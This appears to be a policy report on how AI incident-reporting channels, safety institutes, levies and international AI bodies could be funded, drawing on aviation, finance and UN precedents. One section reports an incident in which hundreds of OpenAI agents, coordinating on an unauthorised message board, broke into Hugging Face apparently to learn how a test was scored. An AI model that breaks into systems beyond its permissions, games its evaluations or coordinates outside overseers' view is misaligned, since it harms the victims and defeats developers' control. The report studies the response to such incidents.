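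A pilot who flies at the wrong altitude can send NASA a report. Analysts read it and may call the pilot for more detail. They then return the part of the form with the pilot's name. The FAA has promised not to use these reports for enforcement, except for accidents or crimes. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, although the FAA may still record the violation.

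ASRS has collected more than two million reports, according to NASA's *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*. ACSF's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) gives an average of 11,000 a month for the first half of 2025, which at that rate would be 132,000 a year. NASA has issued over 8,150 alerts based on the reports, or about one for every 250. It also publishes a searchable database and a monthly newsletter read about 1.5 million times a year.

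In the late 1990s, ASRS cost roughly $2 million a year and received about 30,000 reports annually, or under $70 per report. Electronic filing has since changed the work, so this figure indicates only the rough scale of the cost. ASRS could keep costs this low because its analysts read every report but do not investigate in the field.

A separate agency, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), investigates crashes. It has about 400 staff and a yearly budget of around $140 million, which is about 35 times the old ASRS budget even after doubling the ASRS figure to allow for inflation. This comparison exaggerates the difference in cost between reading reports and investigating crashes, since the NTSB also covers railways, ships, roads and pipelines. But a channel with a budget like ASRS's could not do the NTSB's job.

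The FAA both funds ASRS and enforces aviation rules, so the system depends on keeping reporters' names from the FAA. A separate funder would protect the system further, because the FAA could in principle cut its budget if the reports embarrassed the agency. An AI channel funded by developers would have to keep reporters' names from rival companies as well as from regulators. NASA, which runs ASRS, does not compete with airlines, whereas the Frontier Model Forum's board consists of executives from competing companies.

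Protection also works differently when companies send the reports. Pilots benefit personally from reporting because it gives them a chance to keep their licence. An engineer at an AI developer has no licence to protect and may have to ask the company's lawyers before saying anything.

### Lessons from nine industries

Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, compared incident reporting in nine American industries, including nuclear power, aviation, medicines and dams. They found that few systems try both to help an industry learn and to hold companies responsible. Companies that expect a fine have less reason to volunteer information. A government that wants both may therefore need to pay for two systems.

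Their study supports having a non-regulator run a system for learning. Reporters tend to trust an agency that cannot punish them. A regulator may also avoid asking for reports if it fears that a long list of failures will make it look ineffective. The NTSB has no regulatory powers either. It lets outside experts and interested companies take part in its investigations, and companies have a reason to cooperate because they can learn what the investigators find.

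NASA also runs a reporting system for American railways, modelled on ASRS. According to Wei and Heim, only 23 of about 800 railway companies had joined by 2022, and some later left because they thought it ineffective. An incident channel copied from ASRS could therefore struggle to attract and keep members, even with an independent and trusted operator.

Wei and Heim give several reasons why AI might resemble the railways more than aviation. Competition discourages AI developers from sharing technical details, and their systems can cause harm in many industries at once. Labour unions help run some of the FAA's other reporting programmes, but they hardly exist at AI companies. Working closely with developers could also make their regulator too friendly to the industry.

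The budget also depends on the number of near misses. Wei and Heim cite a healthcare estimate that near misses may be up to 300 times as common as harmful events. If AI had ten harmful incidents a year and 300 near misses for each, a channel could receive 3,000 near-miss reports. At the $450 per report assumed in the table, sorting them would cost $1.35 million, more than the eight investigations. Nobody knows the ratio for AI, but a channel that invites near-miss reports needs a clear reporting threshold or a large intake staff.

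A reporting threshold can also lead to too few reports. Wei and Heim describe carmakers that used unclear rules on reporting defects to deny that faults in their cars were safety problems. They also describe companies that did not report stolen data because it was encrypted, even when the thieves had also taken the key.

### What the Hugging Face investigation took

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July 2026. OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents had probably been responsible. On 26 August it published a report, as did two non-profits, METR and Redwood Research. METR reported that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of the agents had joined the attack.

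At one minute per item, reading them all would take a person nearly 1,170 hours, more than the invented table allows for an entire investigation. Investigators can use software to find the important messages, but someone must then check that it has not missed any.

METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored rather than to steal the answers. A developer that wanted to prevent another attack would therefore have to change what agents could learn or gain by studying the scoring, even if it also hid the answers more carefully.

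Several organisations supplied the labour. Hugging Face had to deal with the intrusion, and OpenAI had to trace it back through its own systems. METR takes no fees from developers, so its donors probably paid for most of its share of the work. Hugging Face, the victim, and METR's donors therefore seem to have paid part of the cost of examining a failure at OpenAI, one of the world's richest start-ups.

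The arrangement worked reasonably well. Outsiders published concrete findings roughly five weeks after OpenAI identified its agents. But GovAI says the investigations were limited and voluntary, and that their narrow scope left important questions unanswered. OpenAI could have declined to cooperate, and non-profits may not have staff free when the next incident happens. The case also attracted a lot of public attention, which a near miss at a smaller developer would not.

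OpenAI has since set up its own process for tracking and disclosing such events. In September it published six cases of unexpected or concerning behaviour, according to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, called the process a step in the right direction but noted that it was internal and voluntary. OpenAI pays for work that a shared channel would otherwise have to fund, but it also decides what to publish, and outsiders cannot tell what it has left out.

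### Who pays for each AI channel

Members' fees support the Frontier Model Forum's information exchange, which has operated since March 2025. Each member also pays its own engineers to prepare warnings and act on them. In its February 2026 progress report, the Forum said it had built legal and technical systems that keep exchanges confidential, protect intellectual property and comply with competition law. Most of that work supports receiving and circulating information. Neither the report nor the original announcement describes a team that investigates members' failures or gives the cost of the exchange.

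This division of labour may make sense while members mostly exchange jailbreaks and warnings about attackers, since a recipient can often test a jailbreak itself. It would be less suitable for reports of an escaped agent, because a rival cannot examine the test environment that failed. The pilot with other AI companies would test the exchange's funding as well as its secrecy. If outsiders can join without paying, the six members will have to pay for the extra work.

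The Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), drafted by members of the Open Secure AI Alliance, would do more of the expensive work because it would review the whole system behind an incident. Nvidia executive Justin Boitano told Axios that SAFE is modelled on the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). He compared the software that surrounds an agent and records its actions to an aircraft's flight recorder, which experts can examine after an accident.

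But ASRS relies on what people write and say, while the NTSB analyses flight recorders. SAFE would therefore combine the inexpensive work of ASRS with the very expensive work of the NTSB, without the NTSB's legal power to demand evidence.

SAFE's deadlines would also impose costs on its members. OpenAI identified its agents on Monday 20 July. If the deadlines had run from that date, OpenAI would have had to submit a confidential report by that Friday and, where appropriate, publish a preliminary one by 19 August, a week before the actual reports appeared. OpenAI could probably have met those deadlines by publishing less, but a start-up with three security engineers might have to stop other work to meet them.

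The Linux Foundation says SAFE should be neutral and independently governed, with no company or part of the industry controlling its findings. Techzine's *Open Secure AI Alliance moves to the Linux Foundation* reports that Nvidia handed the alliance itself to the foundation in September. The published descriptions of SAFE include no budget or fee. The alliance's web page invites companies, researchers and governments to join and lists no dues.

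One way to raise the money is to sell memberships, as another Linux Foundation project, the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), does. It lists its top tier at $350,000, which includes a guaranteed seat on the governing board and influence over strategy. Six such members would contribute $2.1 million, enough to run the hypothetical channel in the table. But selling board seats to large companies would be hard to reconcile with SAFE's promise of neutrality, unless the board had no say over investigations.

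It is also unclear who would report incidents. Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI do not belong to the alliance, according to Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026). All four are in the Frontier Model Forum. Mark Weatherford of Nvidia said in October that the Linux Foundation was vetting hundreds of other applicants. That may show wide interest, but most of the applicants probably do not train the most advanced models.

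Some of the missing developers do work with the Linux Foundation. Techzine lists Anthropic, Google and OpenAI among the backers of Akrites, the foundation's project to repair flaws in open-source software. The project deals with other people's software and rarely requires a developer to admit its own mistakes.

In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for the Department of Homeland Security to set up an information sharing and analysis center (ISAC) for AI, working with CAISI (the government's AI testing center) and the White House's cyber office. It would be the first ISAC devoted to a technology instead of an industry. *Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024) had earlier proposed that Congress create a voluntary national hub for AI incidents.

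By February 2026 officials had drafted a memo on how to create the center but had not set a date. Nick Andersen of CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, told reporters that the government was considering several options, according to Cybersecurity Dive. He wanted to get the design right so that the industry would not build a parallel group. Six months later the industry proposed SAFE.

IT-ISAC's *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* argues for using the existing centers instead of creating a new one, which would save the cost of another secure system and more lawyers. IT-ISAC serves information technology companies and might lose members to a new center, but its argument about duplication is reasonable. However, existing ISACs specialize in attacks by outsiders, so they would have to hire people who understand how AI agents fail.

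The government may also have turned its attention elsewhere. In November, a White House task force was discussing national standards for developers' incident reports, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. CISA was not part of it, Geller (2026) reports in *As the White House touts its AI task force*. Gold Eagle, the clearing house for software flaws found by AI, is already operating, and CISA, the Treasury and the Department of War manage it, according to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*. But Gold Eagle handles flaws that software makers can patch, and there may be nothing to patch when an agent misuses access it should never have had.

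Singapore's Prime Minister Lawrence Wong proposed an international AI incident-reporting pilot, with common incident categories and secure information exchange, at a meeting of 22 countries and the European Commission. According to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026), he said that most of what is known about the safety of frontier models comes from their developers, although governments and businesses that use the models also see serious failures and near misses. He suggested that small groups of interested countries lead the work and build on existing efforts.

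Agreeing on common categories would cost little, but collecting reports from thousands of users would be expensive, and each participating government would presumably have to pay for its own intake office. Press accounts of the proposal mention no budget and no investigators. A pilot meant to find out what works could reasonably start without either, but if it succeeded, somebody would have to investigate the additional reports.

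| Channel | Status in late 2026 | Who pays to run it | Who would investigate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum exchange | Operating since March 2025 | Member companies | Mainly the members themselves |
| SAFE | Draft proposal | Not stated | The member, with a review by SAFE |
| AI ISAC | No launch date announced as of February | Undecided | Undecided |
| Singapore's pilot | Proposed in October | Not stated | Not stated |

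### What GovAI's proposals would require

GovAI sees gaps in existing laws at each stage, from discovering incidents to spreading the lessons. Even the EU, which OpenAI did notify about Hugging Face, does not require an outside investigation or make developers routinely share what they learn. GovAI's brief, by Zaheed Kara, makes seven recommendations, listed in the left column below. The other columns are inferences about what each recommendation would need.

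| GovAI's recommendation | Main cost | Authority needed |
|---|---|---|
| Make near-miss reports compulsory | A larger intake staff | A legal duty with a clear threshold |
| Cover training, testing and internal use | More monitoring by developers | Power over models not yet on sale |
| Investigate serious cases independently | Forensic and AI specialists | Access to logs, staff and models |
| Make it easier to trace agents to their operators | New technical systems | Common rules for developers and perhaps cloud companies |
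| Specify which data developers must keep | Storage and security | A duty to preserve evidence |
| Pilot a safe harbour for early, candid reports | Little money | Power to waive some penalties |
| Follow up on repairs and share lessons | Analysts and inspectors | Power to demand repair plans |

Better tracing could make investigations cheaper. OpenAI identified its agents four days after Hugging Face announced the attack. A victim that could identify an agent's operator immediately might save several days of work. Preserved logs would also help. Developers would pay for tracing and log preservation in advance, but some of the savings would go to victims and investigators.

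Independent investigations would need the most public money. An office of twelve specialists costing $250,000 each would need $3 million a year, as much as the Frontier Model Forum's revenue in 2025. It might handle eight investigations of 1,000 hours each and have time left to check repairs. A case like the Hugging Face one could use up much of that time, so the office would also need a reserve or the right to borrow experts.

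The authority to demand records may be harder to obtain than the $3 million. An investigator who needs the developer's permission can study only what the developer agrees to show. The NTSB can demand records, but it also draws on the expertise of the companies involved. An AI investigator would probably have to rely on the developer's engineers too, because only they fully understand its internal systems.

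The safe harbour is the cheapest item and could bring in many more reports. A promise not to fine the sender would reduce its legal risk but would not stop customers from leaving, and in the earlier example of two rivals, lost advantage made up $2 million of the $3 million cost of a report. Reports would therefore still need to be confidential. GovAI recommends only a pilot, which would show how much of developers' failure to report comes from fear of legal consequences.

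### Whether to charge for reporting

A fee for each report would be the most damaging way to fund a channel, because members could save money by deciding that more events were too minor to report. The channel in the table costs $4,500 per report. An engineer who spends a day describing a near miss costs the company about $1,200, so a fee that covered the channel's costs would make the report almost five times as expensive. If the fee drove away half the reports but the channel still had to run its eight serious investigations, the fee would have to rise to about $8,200.

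Requiring payment to use the channel would also exclude people who notice failures at other companies. CNA reports that developers disclosed several break-ins only after independent researchers found them. Those researchers have no reason to pay to report what they find.

If members pay a yearly fee, sending another report takes only the time to write it. In the hypothetical channel, six members splitting the cost equally would each pay $300,000 a year. The operator still depends on its members, and a member that dislikes an investigation can leave, but withholding a near miss would not reduce a member's fee. Outsiders should be able to report without joining.

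Reporting to ASRS is free, and free reporting is probably the best rule for AI as well. This removes one obstacle, but it doesn't give anyone a positive reason to report. Railway workers can also report for free, and their system has struggled because few companies joined.

Paying for reports could encourage members to file them, but it invites quantity over quality. If a channel took $1,000 off a member's fee for each report, the member could use an AI model to write a hundred trivial ones in an afternoon. Open-source projects already face a similar problem, with overworked maintainers receiving a growing number of AI-generated security reports. When the Linux Foundation announced $12.5 million in grants for open-source security, Greg Kroah-Hartman of the Linux kernel project said grant money alone would not solve this problem, but he thought the Open Source Security Foundation had the resources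 to help maintainers sort the reports.

A better arrangement would let anyone report for free, charge members for detailed alerts and analysis, and keep a separate reserve for investigations. Members would pay into the reserve before anyone knew whose incidents would be investigated. Billing each developer for the investigation of its own incident would bring back the fee per report in its most expensive form, at $150,000 per investigation.

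They could send that bill only to a developer that hid its incident. If outsiders discovered one hidden incident in five, the expected charge for hiding one would be $30,000, far less than the $2 million in advantage the developer would lose by reporting it. This rule would make the payment fairer, but probably only a legal duty to report, with larger penalties, would persuade developers to disclose.

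## Government budgets, compulsory levies and contributions from states

A government can require companies to pay for shared safety work as well as report to it. It can fund the work from taxes or from a levy on developers, which is a payment that firms in an industry must by law make towards a stated activity. It can also help other governments pay for an international body. Taxes and levies stop free riding within a country because nobody may opt out of them, but a government can't tax other governments that use its findings for free.

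### Britain's autumn Budget

The ministry responsible for a public institute usually asks for a sum to fund it, the finance ministry decides how much to allow, and the legislature approves the total. Britain's AI Security Institute gained from this process in autumn 2026, when HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for its tests of AI systems, its research and its work on technical standards. The Treasury did not state how many years the money has to last. Over three years, it would come to £40 million a year.

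techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026), a summary by the British technology industry's trade association, welcomes the money, which techUK had requested in its Budget submission. This is consistent with the theory that companies will want taxpayers to fund tests they would otherwise have to fund themselves. But many of techUK's members buy AI models rather than build them, and they have their own reasons to want those models checked.

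The £120 million covers both coordination and testing. Testing probably takes most of it, since it needs computing power and specialists who could earn more at a developer. If 5% went to agreeing on standards and comparing results with other institutes, coordination would receive £6 million, or £2 million a year over three years. That is slightly less than the Frontier Model Forum's revenue in 2025.

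Incident work has separate funding. According to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026), the Budget gave £40 million to a new National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue AI agents. At the $150,000 a case assumed for the invented incident channel, that would pay for roughly 350 investigations, but the unit will also have to spend money on responding to incidents. Developers elsewhere would benefit only if the unit shared what it learned, which a security body may be reluctant to do.

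Britain also has a "roadmap" for trusted third-party assurance, meaning independent checks on AI systems. techUK notes that the roadmap has no dedicated funding, although a government scheme that buys research and development can now pay for assurance. techUK is a named partner in delivering the roadmap, so it has an interest in getting it funded. Even so, the situation looks like the earlier example, in which three funders each paid for a project and none paid for the office.

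British taxpayers pay to test models that come mostly from American companies, and other countries can read whatever the institute publishes. Britain is like the large member in the earlier example, which paid alone because its own benefit was great enough. Britain gains expertise, access to new models and influence over how other countries test them. A later government that valued these things less could stop paying and wait for somebody else's results.

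### Donated model credits for a public laboratory

The same Budget provides £100 million for an AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect and track biological threats. Two rival developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, will support the lab with up to £200 million in credits for using their models. Google DeepMind and the life sciences company Basecamp Research will contribute expertise, according to Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns*, which adds that details of the lab's remit and operations had yet to emerge.

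The credits are less useful than £200 million in cash, because the figure is a maximum and the lab cannot use credits to pay a virologist or buy a freezer. Still, a laboratory that searches large amounts of biological data for signs of an outbreak could easily spend much of its budget on AI models, so the credits may free cash for other things. They cost the companies less than their face value. If running a model costs a developer 40% of what it charges customers, £200 million of credits would cost £80 million to provide.

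The companies probably benefit too, because scientists who learn to work with a model may keep buying it, and a public role in biosecurity is good for a developer's reputation. Olson thought private benefits like these would get organisations to contribute. The case shows that two competitors will support the same public project. It is weaker evidence that they would fund an incident channel, because each can donate credits without revealing anything to the other or agreeing on how to split a bill.

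Depending on donated models is a small problem while the lab looks for dangerous pathogens, because that work does not involve judging the donors' products. The conflict of interest would become serious if the lab also tested whether those models could help someone make a biological weapon. The government could protect the lab by having donors guarantee the credits for several years, whatever the lab publishes, and by keeping enough cash to pay for other companies' models.

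### When a government changes its priorities

*A Financial Primer on a New International AI Organization* (Curl, 2024) puts the 2024 budget of the American AI Safety Institute at $10 million, compared with £100 million (about $132 million) for its British counterpart. The American figure is too old to show the current budget of the institute, which the government renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025.

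The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses CAISI, made a similar change to its AI consortium in May 2026. The consortium had brought together more than 280 organisations, including companies, non-profits and state governments, to develop guidelines for measuring AI. Members join by contributing expertise, products, data or models. MeriTalk's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members* (2026) reports that NIST removed "safety" from the consortium's name too and added promoting American AI technology to its work. Existing members did not have to reapply but had to sign an amendment accepting the new scope.

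The consortium still has groups working on evaluation methods and on chemical and biological security, so the change mostly redirected the work rather than ending it. A new name is also weak evidence of a smaller budget, since Britain's institute replaced "safety" with "security" in 2025 and then received another £120 million. But the American case shows that a government can rewrite the purpose of a shared body after hundreds of organisations have joined it, and that members may have to accept the new terms or leave.

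Longer budget cycles offer some protection against sudden funding cuts. The EU AI Office, which supervises the most capable general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act, is part of the European Commission and depends on the EU's common budget. National governments and the European Parliament agree on the outline of that budget for seven years at a time. One country's election is therefore unlikely to cut the office's funding suddenly, but the office may also struggle to hire quickly when models improve. By contrast, the CVE list of software flaws nearly stopped in 2025 because it depended on a single government contract.

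### How a regulator charges the firms it supervises

A levy avoids drawing on general taxes. A law specifies which firms must pay and what the money is for. The regulator then estimates its costs for the year, divides them among the firms by a formula, sends the bills and penalises firms that don't pay.

New York's Department of Financial Services charges banks and insurers in this way. Since 2023 it has also charged virtual currency firms, as Mondaq's *What New York Virtual Currency Licensees Should Know About New York's New Assessment Regulation* explains. Each of these firms pays a variable amount, based on the value of its transactions and the assets it holds for customers, plus a flat amount that is the same for every firm. If supervising ten firms cost $10 million and the variable amounts raised $6 million, each firm would also pay $400,000, an equal share of the remaining $4 million.

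DFS sends five bills a year. The first four each cover about a quarter of the estimated cost, and the fifth adjusts the total to match what the department actually spent. The regulator can therefore recover the cost of an unexpectedly busy year, which is a problem for voluntary funds, but firms do not know their final bill until the year is over.

The department began licensing virtual currency firms under a 2015 regulation, but the law at first let it recover its costs only from banks and insurers. The legislature added virtual currency firms in 2022. An outdated levy law can therefore let one industry free ride on others.

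### What New York can charge AI developers for

The same department will soon bill AI developers. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires frontier model developers to report serious incidents and places extra duties on "large frontier developers", those with annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliates' revenue. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the governor signed the final version in March 2026. A new DFS office, DIGIT, will administer the act.

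The New York State Senate's bill for that final version, the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, directs DFS to charge large frontier developers "in pro rata shares" for the direct and indirect costs of administering the act's obligations. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without paying its share. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would not have this power.

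How much developers will have to pay is still uncertain. Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ*, a Ukrainian news report, says that the state budget contains $10.4 million for computer systems and staff to implement the act. It is unclear whether the state will recover that sum from developers. The bill also does not specify whether "pro rata" means equal shares, shares based on revenue, or something else.

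The choice of formula would matter most to the smallest payers. If DFS had to recover $10.4 million from the six developers used earlier to compare membership fees, plus a seventh with $600 million in revenue, equal shares would be about $1.5 million each, or 0.25% of the seventh developer's revenue. If DFS charged by revenue, the seventh would pay about $41,000 and the two largest about $4.1 million each. A developer with $490 million in revenue would pay nothing under either formula, so a company just below the threshold would have some reason to stay there.

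Some of the money would pay for coordination work, because the act requires the office to set up a way for developers and the public to report critical safety incidents, to review developers' reports, and to publish anonymised findings every year from 2028. The judgements in the table are inferences from the bill's text, since DFS has not yet had to decide the harder cases.

| Shared work | Could the levy pay for it? | Reason |
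|---|---|---|
| Receiving and reviewing incident reports | Yes | The act requires it |
| A yearly report with anonymised findings | Yes | The act requires it from 2028 |
| Making developers publish what they learned from an incident | Possibly | The office can write rules on information after an incident |
| Confidential warnings to rival developers | Probably not | The act provides for passing reports to government bodies, not to companies |
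| Building and updating shared tests | Probably not | The act imposes no such task |

The yearly report will be too slow to serve as a warning. The office might not publish anything about a February 2028 incident until January 2029, and by then other developers could have made the same mistake many times.

The office may also receive few reports. A "critical safety incident" generally involves death, injury or catastrophic harm, or a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The incident described in the first section, in which an agent entered a stranger's server, would probably not qualify if nobody was hurt. The levy could therefore fund a well-equipped office that receives almost no reports of the near misses other developers most need to hear about.

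Developers also have reason to tell the office only what they must, because it must consider sending incident reports to the state's attorney general, who can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. American aviation solved this problem by having NASA receive pilots' reports while the regulator paid for the service. New York could likewise use a levy to pay an independent body that kept reporters' names from the department, but the legislature would probably have to authorise it.

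New York has found other money for testing. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), a new research centre at Binghamton University will evaluate advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review the safety frameworks that developers submit. The centre has $55 million in donations and capital. DFS might be able to charge developers for the centre's help with frameworks, since the act requires developers to publish them. Charging for model testing would be harder to justify, because it is less clearly a cost of administering the act.

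### Arguments over levies

The case for a levy follows from the theory of public goods. No developer can opt out while the others pay, and the body the levy funds does not lose money after an unwelcome finding. A regulator would still have to decide how much to raise, and developers would have the same reason to understate the value of the work as they do when their membership fees depend on the value they report.

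The objection that developers will pass the cost on to customers matters little at New York's scale, because customers would hardly notice. For the seven invented developers, $10.4 million is about 0.007% of their combined revenue, or roughly a seventh of a cent on a $20 subscription. Customers also benefit from safer models, so it is not obviously unfair for them to pay.

The burden on small firms is a stronger objection, though a revenue formula or a high threshold can deal with most of it. But revenue is a poor measure of the risk a developer creates. PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations* describes a bill, RAISE Act 2.0, that would cover any developer that had spent more than $1 billion on its models over three years. That would include a start-up with powerful models and few sales. A revenue-based levy on such a firm would be almost nothing, even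 though supervising it might take as much work as supervising a large company.

The EU's Digital Services Act has a similar problem with profits. It lets the European Commission charge the largest online platforms up to 0.05% of their worldwide net income for supervising them. A platform that makes no profit pays nothing, and the others cover the shortfall. The same rule would exempt an AI developer with tens of billions of dollars in revenue and even larger losses. Companies may also challenge levies in court. In 2025 an EU court annulled the Commission's fee decisions for Meta and TikTok because the Commission had adopted its calculation method through the wrong legal procedure.

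Critics of levies also worry that a regulator will become dependent on the companies that pay it. Making payment compulsory reduces that danger but does not remove it, because developers could still lobby the legislature for a smaller budget or threaten to leave the state. Under a revenue formula, if a large developer left, everyone else's bills would rise sharply, as they would in a voluntary body. A regulator that can charge developers for its spending also has little reason to economise, so the legislature should cap what it can charge.

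New York's levy also depends on national politics. The Trump administration prefers a single federal law to separate state laws such as the RAISE Act. If Congress overrode the state laws, the office would probably lose both its duties and the levy that pays for them.

Curl suggests that states pass laws requiring leading AI companies to pay an international body to audit them. He counted about 45 companies able to build their own foundation models (large general-purpose models) and assumed a fee of $200,000 each, which would raise roughly $10 million a year. The fees would help fund definitions or an incident channel only if they exceeded the cost of the audits. The body might then be tempted to require more audits than safety justified.

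### Assessed and voluntary contributions

An international body has no taxpayers, so it usually relies on money from states. Members approve a budget and divide it by an agreed formula, and the share each member owes is its assessed contribution. The body can withdraw privileges from a state that does not pay. A voluntary contribution is whatever a state or another donor chooses to give, often for a particular project.

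The formula for states' contributions can reflect what they gain. The International Maritime Organization charges states according to the tonnage of their merchant fleets, and the World Trade Organization according to their share of trade. For AI, states might pay according to the revenue of the developers based in them or the computing power in their data centres. Either formula would put most of the cost on the United States, giving it the most influence and the most to save by leaving. Both would also leave out some of the benefit, since a country with no AI developers could gain a great deal from a warning about agents that break into hospital computers.

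States dislike promising money every year to a body they do not control, so voluntary contributions have become more important. In 2024, such contributions provided over 75% of the World Health Organization's budget and 95% of the International Organization for Migration's, according to Curl. He reports that some observers thought the World Health Organization was slow to declare the coronavirus an emergency because it feared losing China's contributions. This is hard to prove, since officials facing an unfamiliar disease might have hesitated anyway. But an AI body investigating a failure at an American or Chinese developer would face the same temptation to delay for fear of losing funding.

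Curl therefore recommends that an AI body be able to perform its core functions without voluntary contributions, though donors could still pay for extras such as a single report. He also relays rules proposed by the legal scholar Kristina Daugirdas, which would require a minimum number of donors for each project, cap any one donor's share of a programme's budget, and define in advance which conditions donors may attach. With a cap of 25%, a programme would need at least four donors, and losing one would cut its budget by at most a quarter.

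Assessed contributions need some flexibility. During its debt crisis in 2011, Greece struggled to pay both its own research institutes and CERN, the European physics laboratory. CERN suspended Greece's fees for a time and let it remain a member. The United Nations, by contrast, suspended Lebanon's vote in 2023 over unpaid dues. An AI body could withhold votes or detailed evaluation results from states that didn't pay. But it should keep sending them urgent warnings, because the people harmed by a missed warning might live anywhere.

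Bodies can also earn money. The International Organization for Standardization got nearly a third of its 2023 revenue from royalties on standards that its members sold. Royalties would be a poor way to pay for a common definition of an AI incident, which is most useful if every developer can read it for free.

### What an international AI organisation might cost

Curl looked at the annual budgets of 20 international organisations and sorted them by what they do. From these he estimated yearly costs for an AI organisation with each of six functions:

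| Function | Estimated cost a year |
|---|---|
| Building scientific consensus | $5–50 million |
| Political coordination | $50–500 million |
| Enforcing standards | $50–500 million |
| Managing systemic risks and responding to crises | $100 million–1 billion |
| Joint research | $1–10 billion |
| Sharing the benefits of AI | $1–10 billion |

"Political coordination" here means helping states to set standards and make policy together, which is much broader than the coordination work of a shared safety network. The invented incident channel cost $1.8 million a year, less than 4% of the bottom of Curl's range. Some work on comparing evaluation methods is closer to building scientific consensus. Curl's main example of that function, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, has a budget of $10 million a year and relies on volunteers. He expects an AI equivalent to need more money, because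 AI changes too quickly for a report every five to seven years and it would have to pay its experts.

The top of each range is ten times the bottom, so the estimates can rule out a budget of $1 million or $20 billion for political coordination but are too wide to help choose between $60 million and $300 million. They also reflect what states have given to other bodies, which may be less than those bodies needed. Curl calls the budgets imperfect proxies. He thinks politics is a bigger obstacle than money for this function, since states may refuse to let an international body, however well funded it is, make decisions about a technology they consider strategically important.

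### The network of AI institutes

Governments have so far preferred a looser arrangement. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. According to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the members met with companies and civil society groups in Seoul in July 2026 to compare evaluation tools and discuss the difficulty of testing AI agents. The network also completed its first guidance on best practice.

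In 2024 Curl described the network as decentralised. Institutes could share information without every member's agreement, and each government decided how much to spend and on what. But he found that the network lacked formal coordination procedures. Because each government funds its own institute, the people who draft shared guidance or organise a meeting are presumably paid by their own governments. A member that does more of this work bears more of the cost, and the others can use the guidance even if they did less.

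Rebecca Finlay, who runs the non-profit Partnership on AI, proposes strengthening the network by linking it to the UN's Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 researchers that all 193 UN member states agreed to establish (Finlay, 2026, *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*). The panel could draw on the institutes' tests, and the institutes would hear from countries that have no institute. However, someone would have to manage the link, and neither side has an obvious reason to volunteer its staff.

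A permanent secretariat could do this work. For example, eight people at $200,000 each, plus $900,000 for meetings, translation and a secure system, would cost $2.5 million a year. Split equally among the ten members, that would be $250,000 each, which is little for Britain's institute but perhaps a lot for Kenya's. If members instead paid in proportion to the size of their economies, Kenya would owe around $5,000 and the United States nearly half the total. If the United States then withdrew, the budget would lose more than $1 million. Capping the largest share would limit that risk. The United Nations caps its largest member's share of the regular budget at 22%, which would be $550,000 here.

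Besides costing money, a secretariat would need instructions that all ten governments could accept, and members that now work together informally might have to wait for formal approval. But the network would gain staff whose main job was to keep the common methods up to date, and who would stay when one government lost interest.

### Promises made in 2026

In September 2026 a group of governments called for much more ambitious cooperation, without mentioning a budget, formula, pledge or any other way to pay for it (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). They asked companies to accept mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation. They asked governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that every region has access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. They also asked UN member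 states to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification, and bring states together when AI capabilities cross agreed thresholds.

*Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that leaders and ministers from 21 countries and the European Commission had signed the call by 22 September. If the new institution's cost fell within Curl's range for political coordination and the 21 countries split it equally, each would pay between $2.4 million and $24 million a year. Germany could afford that more easily than Moldova. Several of the countries best able to pay had not signed, including the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India.

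A short declaration by heads of government rarely includes a budget, and negotiators can settle the funding later. But the signatories also asked for access to evaluation in every region, which would mean wealthier states paying for poorer ones. That promise is harder to keep than an agreement on a common definition, because its cost rises with each country that takes it up.

Britain, France and Japan did sign a second text in November. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine states and nine companies as signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could contain testing protocols, benchmarking tools and results. They also committed to sharing information and setting up early warning systems, but agreed only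 to explore whether a new mechanism for cooperation would help. The declaration mentions resources only once, in relation to developers' internal governance.

The repository would be a public good, since Google and Meta could use it without having signed anything. If three people at $200,000 each maintained it, the 18 signatories could split the cost at about $33,000 each. Negotiating the split might cost some of them more than that, so one signatory could host it instead. Britain could run it for three years with about 1% of the AI Security Institute's new £120 million. The other signatories would then depend on Britain, so they should agree in advance on who would take over if it stopped paying.

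## Competition law and jointly funded safety work

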